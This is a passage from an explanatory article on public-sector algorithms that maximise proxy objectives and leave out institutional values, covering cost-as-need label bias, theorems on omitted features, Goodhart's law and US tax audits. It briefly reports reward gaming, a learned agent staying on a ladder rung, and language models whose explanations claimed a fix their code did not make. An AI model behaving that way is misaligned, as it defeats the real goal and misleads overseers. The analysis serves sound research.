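# When an algorithm maximises a measure that leaves out what a public institution values

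## How a public decision becomes something an algorithm can maximise

Public agencies, hospitals and aid organisations use algorithms to help decide which tax returns to audit, who receives a donor liver, where a refugee family will live and which households get cash. Most of these algorithms optimise, which means they search through the decisions open to the agency for the one that gives the highest or lowest value of a formula called the objective function. In 2021 Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, reported hundreds of automated decision systems in American government, in fields from education and child welfare to housing and immigration.

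An objective function, the formula an algorithm maximises, usually contains one measurable quantity, such as money recovered or people in work. A public agency must also obey the law, treat like cases alike, give reasons and hear appeals, and much of this is left out of the formula. An algorithm can therefore do well on its objective function while recommending decisions that the agency ought not to take. The problem is partly mathematical, since theorems describe what happens to valued things that a formula omits. It is also political, since some scholars hold that certain decisions should not rest on predictions about individuals at all. Both parts of the problem depend on how a public duty is turned into a formula.

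### What a public institution answers for

Institutional values are what law, mandate or professional duty obliges a public body to respect, both in how it decides and in the results. Scholars of public administration commonly separate values concerning process from those concerning results. De Graaf and Paanakker (2015), in *Good governance*, distinguish performance values, such as effectiveness and efficiency, from procedural values, such as lawfulness and transparency. The conflict between those two pairs was the most common in their study. Jensen, Schott and Steen, in *Value Conflicts in Public Organizations*, describe a similar strain, in which managerial reforms and privatisation have pressed agencies to pursue efficiency and innovation alongside the older duties of integrity, neutrality and legality.

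For algorithms, the useful division is between outcomes and procedures. Outcomes include need met, revenue collected and lives saved. Procedures include equal treatment, giving reasons, a right of appeal and, where the agency owes it, consent. An outcome can enter an objective function as soon as somebody finds a way to measure it, but procedures are harder to include. Suppose two offices select the same hundred families for a benefit, but only one explains its decisions and hears appeals. A formula based only on who was selected gives both offices the same score. Equal treatment is partly measurable, because an analyst can at least count how often an algorithm selects or wrongly flags members of different groups.

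People outside government seem to care about procedure. Schiff and colleagues showed 1,460 American adults short descriptions of algorithms in child welfare and criminal justice, and randomly varied whether the system was biased, was opaque or lacked human contact. Bias lowered respondents' ratings of government by about a third of a standard deviation and opacity by about a quarter, including among people the system would not affect personally. The cases were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence of what people say they value than of how they would behave.

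An institution can also narrow its own aims before any programmer does. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2013 and 2019 and demanded back their entire allowances. An automatic system singled out some of the parents, and the officials who checked its results rarely corrected them. But de Graaf, in *Value-Based Governance* (2025), traces the problem to ministers and parliament, who had made preventing fraud the overriding priority, and to a law that allowed no exception for hardship. An algorithm that implemented this policy exactly would have left out fairness because the policy itself did.

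### From a mandate to a target variable

A mandate is typically a sentence in a statute or charter, such as an instruction to protect children from abuse, collect the tax that people owe, or care for the sickest patients. A model cannot learn from that sentence, so developers train it on a table of past cases. One column, the target variable, records the outcome they train the model to predict. If no column records what the institution values, the developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure.

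Welfare fraud shows how a measure can differ from what an institution wants to detect. Fraud requires intent, and no benefits database records people's intentions. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the UK Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy for fraud. Inaccuracies include honest mistakes as well as lies. Independent investigations later found that the errors of the department's algorithm were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other characteristics.

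Often there is no agreement about what the column should be. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built, bought or managed machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries. They contrast this work with decision support in a cockpit, where everyone wants the plane to stay in the air and knows roughly how to keep it there. A police department that wants to "treat all crime equally" could mean sending officers where crime is most frequent, so as to make the most arrests, or giving a crime in a quiet district the same chance of a police response as one in a busy district. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months studying a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. They add that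 a person's circumstances may stabilise and worsen again several times, which makes it hard to say when an intervention has succeeded. The developers must still pick a column, and so they settle a question that the institution may have left open.

### Training and allocation

Once there is a target variable, two separate pieces of work follow. The first is training, which makes predictions accurate. Let xᵢ stand for what the agency knows about person i, and yᵢ for the target variable in that person's record. The developers look for a function f that makes the average error over n past cases as small as possible:

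minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how far a prediction is from the recorded value, such as the squared difference between them.

The other piece of work is allocation, which turns predictions into decisions. Suppose the agency has k places on a programme, and let dᵢ equal 1 if person i gets a place and 0 if not. A common rule is:

maximise Σ dᵢ f(xᵢ), subject to Σ dᵢ ≤ k

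The limit on places is a constraint, a condition that a solution must meet regardless of the effect on the objective function. If this is the only constraint, the solution is to rank everybody by f(xᵢ) and take the top k. When an agency assigns people to locations instead of ranking them, as with refugees and towns, it can use a similar sum with a limit for each town.

There are thus two objective functions, and a value can drop out of either. If it drops out in training, because yᵢ records the wrong thing, more data and a better model only make the algorithm better at predicting the wrong thing. If it drops out in allocation, the predictions may be accurate but used badly. Suppose one patient has a 90% risk of an emergency admission, which a visiting nurse could reduce to 85%, and another has a 50% risk, which the nurse could reduce to 20%. Ranking patients by risk sends the nurse to the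 first, although the visits would do much more good for the second. The police department faces the same issue even with a reliable forecast of crime, because it must still decide whether to deploy its officers to make the most arrests or to provide equal protection.

Evaluation tends to stop after training. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers test most such systems for predictive accuracy, but nobody has to show that the decisions made with them improved anyone's life. They cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which found little or no effect on students. In another case, a large pilot gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

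### Predicted cost in place of need

The best-documented example of a target variable leaving out something an institution values comes from American health care. Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help with coordination. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score around 200 million people a year, and both government agencies and private hospitals use them.

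The health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from the programme. This let them rank patients by need instead of estimating the programme's effect on each person. The developers then needed a measure of need, and chose each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The algorithm used insurance claims and did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. Primary-care doctors received the details of other patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

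The researchers obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars in the following year and White patients 4,995. But Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This happened because the health system spent 1,801 dollars a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate how ill Black patients were.

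This is called label bias, where "label" means the target variable. Obermeyer and colleagues define it as the difference between an ideal prediction that nobody can observe and the prediction of an algorithm trained on the available label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives other examples, including arrest records that reflect where police patrol and medical records that miss illness in people who receive worse care.

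To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same inputs and method and differed only in the target variable. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
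| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients and moderately reduced the ability to find expensive patients. A larger rise reported in the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, is often cited in place of this result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, gives it as the effect of relabelling. The larger rise comes from a separate simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It shows how large the gap was, but no retrained model achieved it.

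Doctors closed little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that kept the algorithm's scores and otherwise enrolled patients at random. If the same number of places had gone to the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% of those enrolled would have been Black.

The software did what its developers intended and the spending figures were correct, so the fault here was neither a coding error nor bad data in the usual sense. It also differs from an unlawful rule such as that of Robodebt, an Australian scheme. De Graaf recounts that Robodebt calculated welfare debts by averaging a year's earnings until a federal court ruled it unlawful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the American algorithm broke no regulator's rule.

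An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it either, because such a test compares the predictions with the proxy that is in doubt. Coston proposes a further check, in which the evaluator names an outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race, and requires the model's expected loss on that outcome to be greater than its loss on every acceptable proxy. In an admissions example, the test could establish this for gender but not for race. The check is sensible, but it depends on the evaluator's list of acceptable proxies. If cost were on that list, a score that predicted cost well and race badly would pass.

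The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the manufacturer had not yet released the improvements more widely, but planned to. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote that year to the head of UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, which its subsidiary Optum had developed, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) opens with the case before setting out the civil rights organisation's call for equity audits and a community veto. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence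 in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey in 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes that include fraud detection and prior authorisation.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, and the evidence supports them for this algorithm. But the fix requires data that include a better measure. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor also receive fewer of those, so changing the label may leave some of the original bias.

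Choosing the target is still not routine, even with the newest tools. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. They tested whether the models could handle a problem closely related to the cost problem, in which past decisions had altered the recorded outcomes. Children whom an agency investigated and helped may have come to less harm as a result. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome and X the known facts about the case. It will then understate the danger of leaving such children alone, E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. One remedy is to train only on cases that received no intervention, provided the known facts capture what set those cases apart. Without a hint in the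 request, the five newest models handled the problem in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of health-care answers. In 86 of 150 child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but wrote code that did not address it. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, success across the models reached 99 to 100%, so the models can write the right code if the analyst knows what to ask for.

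### Where the choices lie

A value can also go missing in places other than the target variable. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) identifies the judgements about right and wrong at each stage of building an optimisation. Three are part of the model itself. The objective function sets what counts as better, the decision variable sets what the decision-maker may change, and the constraints set which options are allowed. In the care-management programme, the decision variable was who got a place, so paying for more places was never considered. The later stages are measurement, where someone decides what to count and how; computing, where programmers may replace a hard problem with an easier one that has a different answer; and application, where an official decides that the best solution on paper is the right thing to do.

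From these stages they draw six problems that users of optimisation tend to neglect:

- values that the model omits or puts in the wrong place;
- decisions treated as separate when they affect one another;
- people whose interests differ from the decision-maker's;
- biased or imprecise measurement;
- careless approximation;
- the use of the word "optimal" as if it were a justification.

On the last point they note that a suitable choice of objective function and constraints can make any decision whatever come out as optimal.

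A value may be left out of a formula carelessly or deliberately. The formula is the same either way, so an inquiry into the reason needs evidence about the people who wrote it. It also matters whether a value is the objective to be maximised or a constraint. Suppose a city wants affordable transport in poor districts. It can contract with companies that maximise profit subject to a minimum level of service there, or it can run a public service that maximises access subject to a budget. Both designs include access and money, but a company maximising profit has no reason to exceed the minimum. It therefore tends to provide exactly that level, and the poor districts may end up with much less service than under the public design.

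Laufer and colleagues mostly take the viewpoint of whoever builds the model. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the relationship between the people who delegate a task and the system that carries it out. He uses the principal-agent framework from economics, in which the agent given a task may not do what the principal wants. He argues that when the agent is an AI system, misalignment has three sources. It can come from objectives, when the objective function is a poor proxy for the true goal; from information, when the people responsible cannot observe or verify what the system does; and from principals, because those who build, buy and live under a system often want incompatible things.

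Predictive policing, LaCroix's main example, involves all three axes. The models learn from arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Patrols sent to heavily policed districts then produce more arrests there, and the next model learns from those. Developers, police and residents each know different things about the system, and the residents, who are most affected, have the least power to correct it. LaCroix argues that improving one axis does not guarantee improvement on the others. His framework helps diagnose misalignment, but it does not provide a way to measure how severe it is or to decide whose claim should prevail.

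In the care-management case, changing the target variable dealt with the algorithm's objective but left other problems. One was lack of information. Outside researchers found the bias only because they had a rare chance to see the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective function together. Another was whose aims the algorithm should serve. The programme existed partly to save money, so an insurer that wanted lower bills could reasonably have found the original algorithm well aligned with its aims, while a seriously ill patient just below the 97th percentile could not. Predicting illness instead of cost favours the patient, and someone at the health system or the manufacturer needs the authority to make that choice.

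## What the mathematics says about values left out of the objective

In the care-management case, the developers could replace cost with illness because the hospital's records included diagnoses. Often no usable record of a value exists, so it stays out of the objective function. In a small mathematical model, full optimisation reduces the omitted value to the lowest level possible if it competes with the measured one for money or time. Whether this leaves the institution worse off than before depends on where it started.

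### Why omitted features fall

The model comes from two computer scientists at Berkeley. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each number is the level of some feature that people care about, such as health or the speed of decisions. The model has four other parts:

- true utility, u(s), which depends on all n features and gives the real value of a state;
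- a proxy, û(s), which depends on only some of them;
- a cost function, c(s), where a state is affordable only if c(s) ≤ 0;
- a lower bound, bᵢ, below which feature i cannot fall.

All three functions are continuous, and each increases with every feature it depends on, so more of any feature is better but also costs more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an algorithm maximises the proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on that feature. Spending those resources on a measured feature would then raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the maximum.

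The argument applies however much the omitted feature matters, so a value that everybody considers vital falls as far as a trivial one. The proof does require the omitted feature to use up a resource that the measured features could use instead. Hearing appeals meets this condition because it takes staff time. If respecting a value uses no such resource, maximising the proxy creates no pressure against it, but does not protect it either.

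### An agency with two services

A numerical example from the philosopher Sven Neth makes the size of the effect easier to see. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses happiness and beauty as the two features, but the numbers work equally well for a benefits agency. Suppose the agency decides claims, which it counts, and explains its decisions to claimants, which it does not. Let x be the amount of the first service and y the amount of the second, in units of equal worth, so that true utility is x + y. Each extra unit of either service takes twice as much staff time as the one before, and the total is limited:

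2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The agency does best by splitting its effort equally, at about (3.32, 3.32), for a value of 6.64. An algorithm that maximises x alone ends at about (4.25, 0), for a value of 4.25. The table shows an agency that starts at (3, 3), first uses its spare staff time on x, and then takes time away from y.

| Step | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
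| Spend all spare time on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the measure and the true value rise together. Then each unit of explanation the agency gives up brings a smaller gain in decided claims, until the last unit brings only 0.08 units. The measure improves at every step, so an official who looked only at x would see no reason to stop.

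An agency that starts at (2, 2), by contrast, gains slightly, because its true value rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the result is lopsided. Maximising an incomplete measure can therefore help an institution that starts out doing badly enough.

The obvious repair is to set a minimum for y. If the agency requires y ≥ 2, maximising x gives (4, 2), with a value of 6. This recovers most of what the unconstrained algorithm lost, but an agency that began at (3, 3) would do no better than if it had done nothing. A floor of 3 would give 6.58, while a floor of 4 would overshoot, giving (2, 4) and a value of 6 again. To enforce any floor, the agency must measure y at least well enough to tell when it is too low, and y may have been left out because nobody could measure it.

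If the agency can measure y fully, it can include y in the objective function, but it must then choose a weight. If it maximises 4x + y, counting a decided claim at four times its true value, the result is again (4, 2). Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that cover everything but value some of it wrongly. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A controller that values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest score will choose the crash. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a single misjudged state can produce such an outcome. The proof concerns the worst possible error and does not show that errors of this kind are common.

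### Goodhart's law

Before anyone optimised it, x might have looked like a good guide to the agency's work. Offices with larger budgets would tend to both decide more claims and explain more decisions, so the two would rise together across offices. But within one office on a fixed budget, more of one eventually means less of the other. This is one way to arrive at Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

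Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts publications. At first, its research may improve as the count goes up. Later its members discover that they can publish many versions of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The count rose with the quality of research only while nobody was trying hard to increase it.

Treating a correlation in past data as evidence of what maximisation will do is a statistical mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two formally. Even when a proxy M and a target V are positively correlated, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. The paper adds that this does not make every proxy harmful, since the result depends on the measure, the options available and the setting. An agency therefore has to check a proxy under the decisions it will be used to make,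 not only against old records.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

The theorem shows what happens to omitted features, but not whether the result is bad. Suppose a unit of the measured service is worth 2, a unit of the unmeasured service is worth 1, both cost the same, and the agency can afford five units in total. Spending the whole budget on the measured service gives both the highest proxy score and the highest true value, 10, so the omission does no harm in this case.

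Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule such cases out by assuming that, for every number v, the set of states with c(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ v is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. They prove that, under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces true utility to any given level, provided the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

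The paper illustrates this with a website that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the algorithm maximised only revenue and engagement quality, total value across all four goals rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. Total value ended below its starting point whichever two goals the algorithm maximised.

Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak to explain why optimisation does harm. The benefits agency satisfies it, yet an agency starting at (2, 2) gains from maximising x. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough, and here y cannot fall below zero.

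He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of states doesn't change, so the best point is still (3.32, 3.32) and the algorithm still ends in the same poor corner. But compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the case is the same in every practical respect.

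In its place he proposes two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every affordable state in which it sits at that bound is worse than today.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy does not achieve the best result. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves the institution worse off than doing nothing would, which is proxy failure in the full sense. The agency satisfies Minimal Balance wherever it starts. It satisfies Actual Balance at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

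These conditions also require less information about utility. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only ranking states from best to worst. This suits public bodies, which can seldom put exact numbers on their values.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem already implies that every omitted feature falls to its lower bound, and the condition adds that this would be worse than today. Neth defends it by saying that the world is usually somewhat well-rounded, and that there is often some reason for the way things are. That defence is more convincing for a service that works tolerably than for one that is failing. Still, an institution can try to apply the condition without any mathematics, by asking whether it would be worse off than it is now if it stopped explaining decisions altogether, however many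 claims it decided.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state that maximises the proxy:

ideal proxy loss = max u(s) − u(s*)

actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

For the agency, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from a start at (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most that better measurement could be worth to the agency, which should discover its true utility function and maximise that if doing so would use up less than 2.40 units of value. An agency that did not yet know its true utility could not calculate this figure, so it is more useful for thinking about the problem than for setting a budget.

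### Changing the measure, or stopping

If a fixed proxy eventually goes wrong, the institution could replace it before that happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out how. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost:

(∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

At (4, 2), the agency's sensitivity to y is four times its sensitivity to x, so an extra hour spent on explanations does four times as much good as one spent on claims. The method is to build a proxy from the most and least sensitive features, hold the others constant, optimise for a short time, and then choose the features again. Under compactness and some standard assumptions about the shape of the functions, this leads to the best possible state.

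Neth replies that the method needs the same information that people lacked when they turned to a proxy. Every feature has to be measurable, because the method may use any of them next, and calculating sensitivity also requires knowing the true utility. For an agency with only two services, the method amounts to measuring both, which leaves nothing out of the objective.

A more modest version holds the omitted features at their current level and improves only the rest. Starting from (3, 3), the agency would keep y at 3 and reach 6.58, about nine-tenths of the available improvement. From (2, 2) it would reach 6. This works well here because the agency starts balanced, but an algorithm can hold a feature constant only if someone can tell which of its actions affect that feature.

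The other remedy, stopping when things get worse, requires much less knowledge. Managers need only a sense of whether the service as a whole is improving or declining, and Neth considers this a plausible approach for public policy. In the table, a manager who stopped the algorithm at the first sign of decline would keep most of the gain. But the harm may appear late or have some other cause, and an agency may have legal or institutional reasons to continue after people notice it. Many allocation programs also find the maximum in a single run, so there is no gradual decline to observe. To use this remedy, an agency would have to introduce its new rule in stages and check for harm after each one.

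An institution can also optimise less from the start. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the best-scoring options, for instance the top tenth, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits how much a flawed measure can distort a decision, but it reduces performance somewhat when the measure is good.

### Limits of the model

The theorem describes where the process ends, but not how quickly it gets there. An institution may reach the harmful stage within a month, or may replace the software long before reaching it. The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each feature as an expected value, which keeps the results but ignores any concern about how features vary together. The model further assumes that the right trade-offs exist and only the measurements are missing. The police department that had not decided what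 treating all crime equally meant may have no agreed true utility for the measure to depart from.

Perhaps the model's largest gap for a public body is that it leaves out how claimants, teachers and caseworkers change their behaviour when they learn what an institution measures. Economists had studied this problem for decades before it came up in AI.

### Staff who respond to a measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover, and so preferred a fixed salary. Judging teachers by test scores also led to some cheating, as in 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide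 test to improve her own rating.

The economists model a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody measures. The school pays a salary plus a bonus at rate α for measured results. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one makes the other more burdensome for the teacher, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly the burden of each task grows. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the random error in the test. When the tasks compete, the term B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ reduces the best bonus, and reduces it more if thinking is more valuable to the school. The best bonus can be zero or even negative, even if the test is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0),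 because the test still does not measure thinking.

They prove a starker result for a building contractor whose work is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail. If the contractor can move effort freely between tasks, any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to move all effort away from quality. A fixed fee is then best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding another task that competes with it for effort.

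This applies directly to officials whose managers judge them by an algorithm's target, but less well to the algorithm itself. The fixed fee works because people will do some work without a bonus and, by assumption, are willing to divide that work as their employer prefers. Software has no such motivation, so removing its objective function would not lead it to explain its decisions. Two other suggestions in the same article are easier to adapt. An employer can restrict what people do instead of rewarding results, and can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another. An agency could leave the counting and scheduling to software and keep hearings for people, provided the work can be divided.

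In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) consider a manager who divides resources between two goals, one well measured and one badly measured, and who knows more than the employer about what each needs. They find that the employer can do best by appointing someone who cares more about the badly measured goal than the employer does. The manager's bias offsets the bonus's pull towards the well-measured goal, so the employer can still reward that goal strongly. By analogy, an agency might want the officials who review an algorithm's recommendations to care especially about what it omits. These officials would also need the time and authority to overrule the algorithm. The Dutch officials who checked the childcare fraud system rarely overruled it.

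### Rewarding a step towards the goal

An objective function can also go wrong by including too much. Institutions often reward intermediate steps because the final result is rare or slow to appear. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small reward for a step can prevent the result.

The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the intermediate state has a reward of −1 because it takes effort, and the goal has a large reward, M. In each period, the system can stay where it is or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε. From the intermediate state, the system can move to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per period.

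Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Always moving on earns about 0.97 per period. Suppose the designers give the step a reward of 5, as encouragement. By the new measure, a system that stays at the step forever collects 5 per period, while one that keeps moving on collects about 1.03. The system therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with even a slight mixture of reward and expected future reward, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

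Such mixtures can arise unintentionally. People choose vegetables because they want to be healthy, and a system that learns from their choices may conclude that they like vegetables. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which a program learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The program had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed the ladder and then stayed on the top rung.

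A setting is vulnerable when the system can reach the real goal only occasionally but can repeat a useful, costly step at will. Employment services may fit this description, because a jobseeker who finds work leaves the caseload, while one who finishes a training course can be sent on another. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too restrictive for real settings. The result also concerns systems that act repeatedly, so it is less relevant to an algorithm that assigns each person once.

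### Judging an algorithm by one outcome

Omitted values also distort comparisons between an algorithm and the people it might replace. Suppose a human official runs the benefits agency at (3.32, 3.32) and an algorithm would run it at (4.25, 0). Researchers who count only decided claims will find the algorithm 28% better, even though it is 36% worse by true value, because they have scored only one of the official's two goals.

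Omitted payoff bias arises when a measure leaves out part of the payoff, which is everything the decision-maker values in the result. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) addresses this bias in a study of bail. American judges decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and New York law requires judges there to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict that risk.

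The researchers then simulated past cases under a different release rule. Releasing defendants in order of predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They also relied on cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

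Judges might still have been pursuing another goal, such as racial equality or the prevention of violent crime, so the researchers checked those outcomes too. They found that a release rule could reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities at the same time, and that every category of crime fell, including the most violent. These results rule out the most likely explanations for the judges' apparent mistakes, though they don't prove that judges had no other goals.

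The check was feasible because the law keeps the purpose of bail narrow. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which court data do not record. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than every judge, that would not show that any sentence was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the human decision-maker out of the comparison and changing only the algorithm's objective, as they have done with American tax audits.

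## Tax audits in the United States: finding overclaimed credits instead of unpaid tax

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States and also pays out much of the country's support for low-paid workers. The largest of these payments, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. Software chooses most of the claimants the IRS audits, and it does not use race. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited Black claimants at at least about three times the rate of other claimants. In simulations, much of this gap came from the IRS's choice to look for overclaimed credits instead of unpaid tax.

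### The credit and the letter audit

The EITC is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the IRS pays the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to 496 dollars to a worker without children and up to 6,143 dollars to one with three or more. To claim a child, the taxpayer must be the child's parent, step-parent or other specified relative and must live with the child for more than half the year. A woman who helps to support her unmarried partner's son all year cannot claim him. Official estimates suggest that around a quarter of EITC payments are improper, partly because the rules are so complicated.

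The IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by letter. It asks the taxpayer for documents that support the claim, and in about two-thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends. If no reply arrives by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. A typical letter audit takes the taxpayer about 30 hours and costs $643 in time and expenses.

About three-quarters of the EITC audits in 2014 came from a system called the Dependent Database, which the IRS introduced in 2001. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how it works. Rules first flag suspicious returns, such as those of two people who claim the same child. Some rules compare the return with child-support records and with Kidlink, a database that links children to their birth parents. A model based on past audits then gives each flagged return a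 risk score. Finally, the IRS starts from the highest score and works down until it has filled its planned number of audits.

GAO found that nobody had systematically reviewed all the parts of this system. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring model had 44 rules for predicting an error, and combined them in a way that could give a return a lower score for breaking additional rules.

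### Measuring a gap that the records do not show

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so audit rates by race have to be estimated. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates them from about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed. The team included Treasury and IRS economists, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study.

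They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G):

Pr(Black | F, S, G) ∝ Pr(F | Black) × Pr(S | Black) × Pr(G | Black) × Pr(Black)

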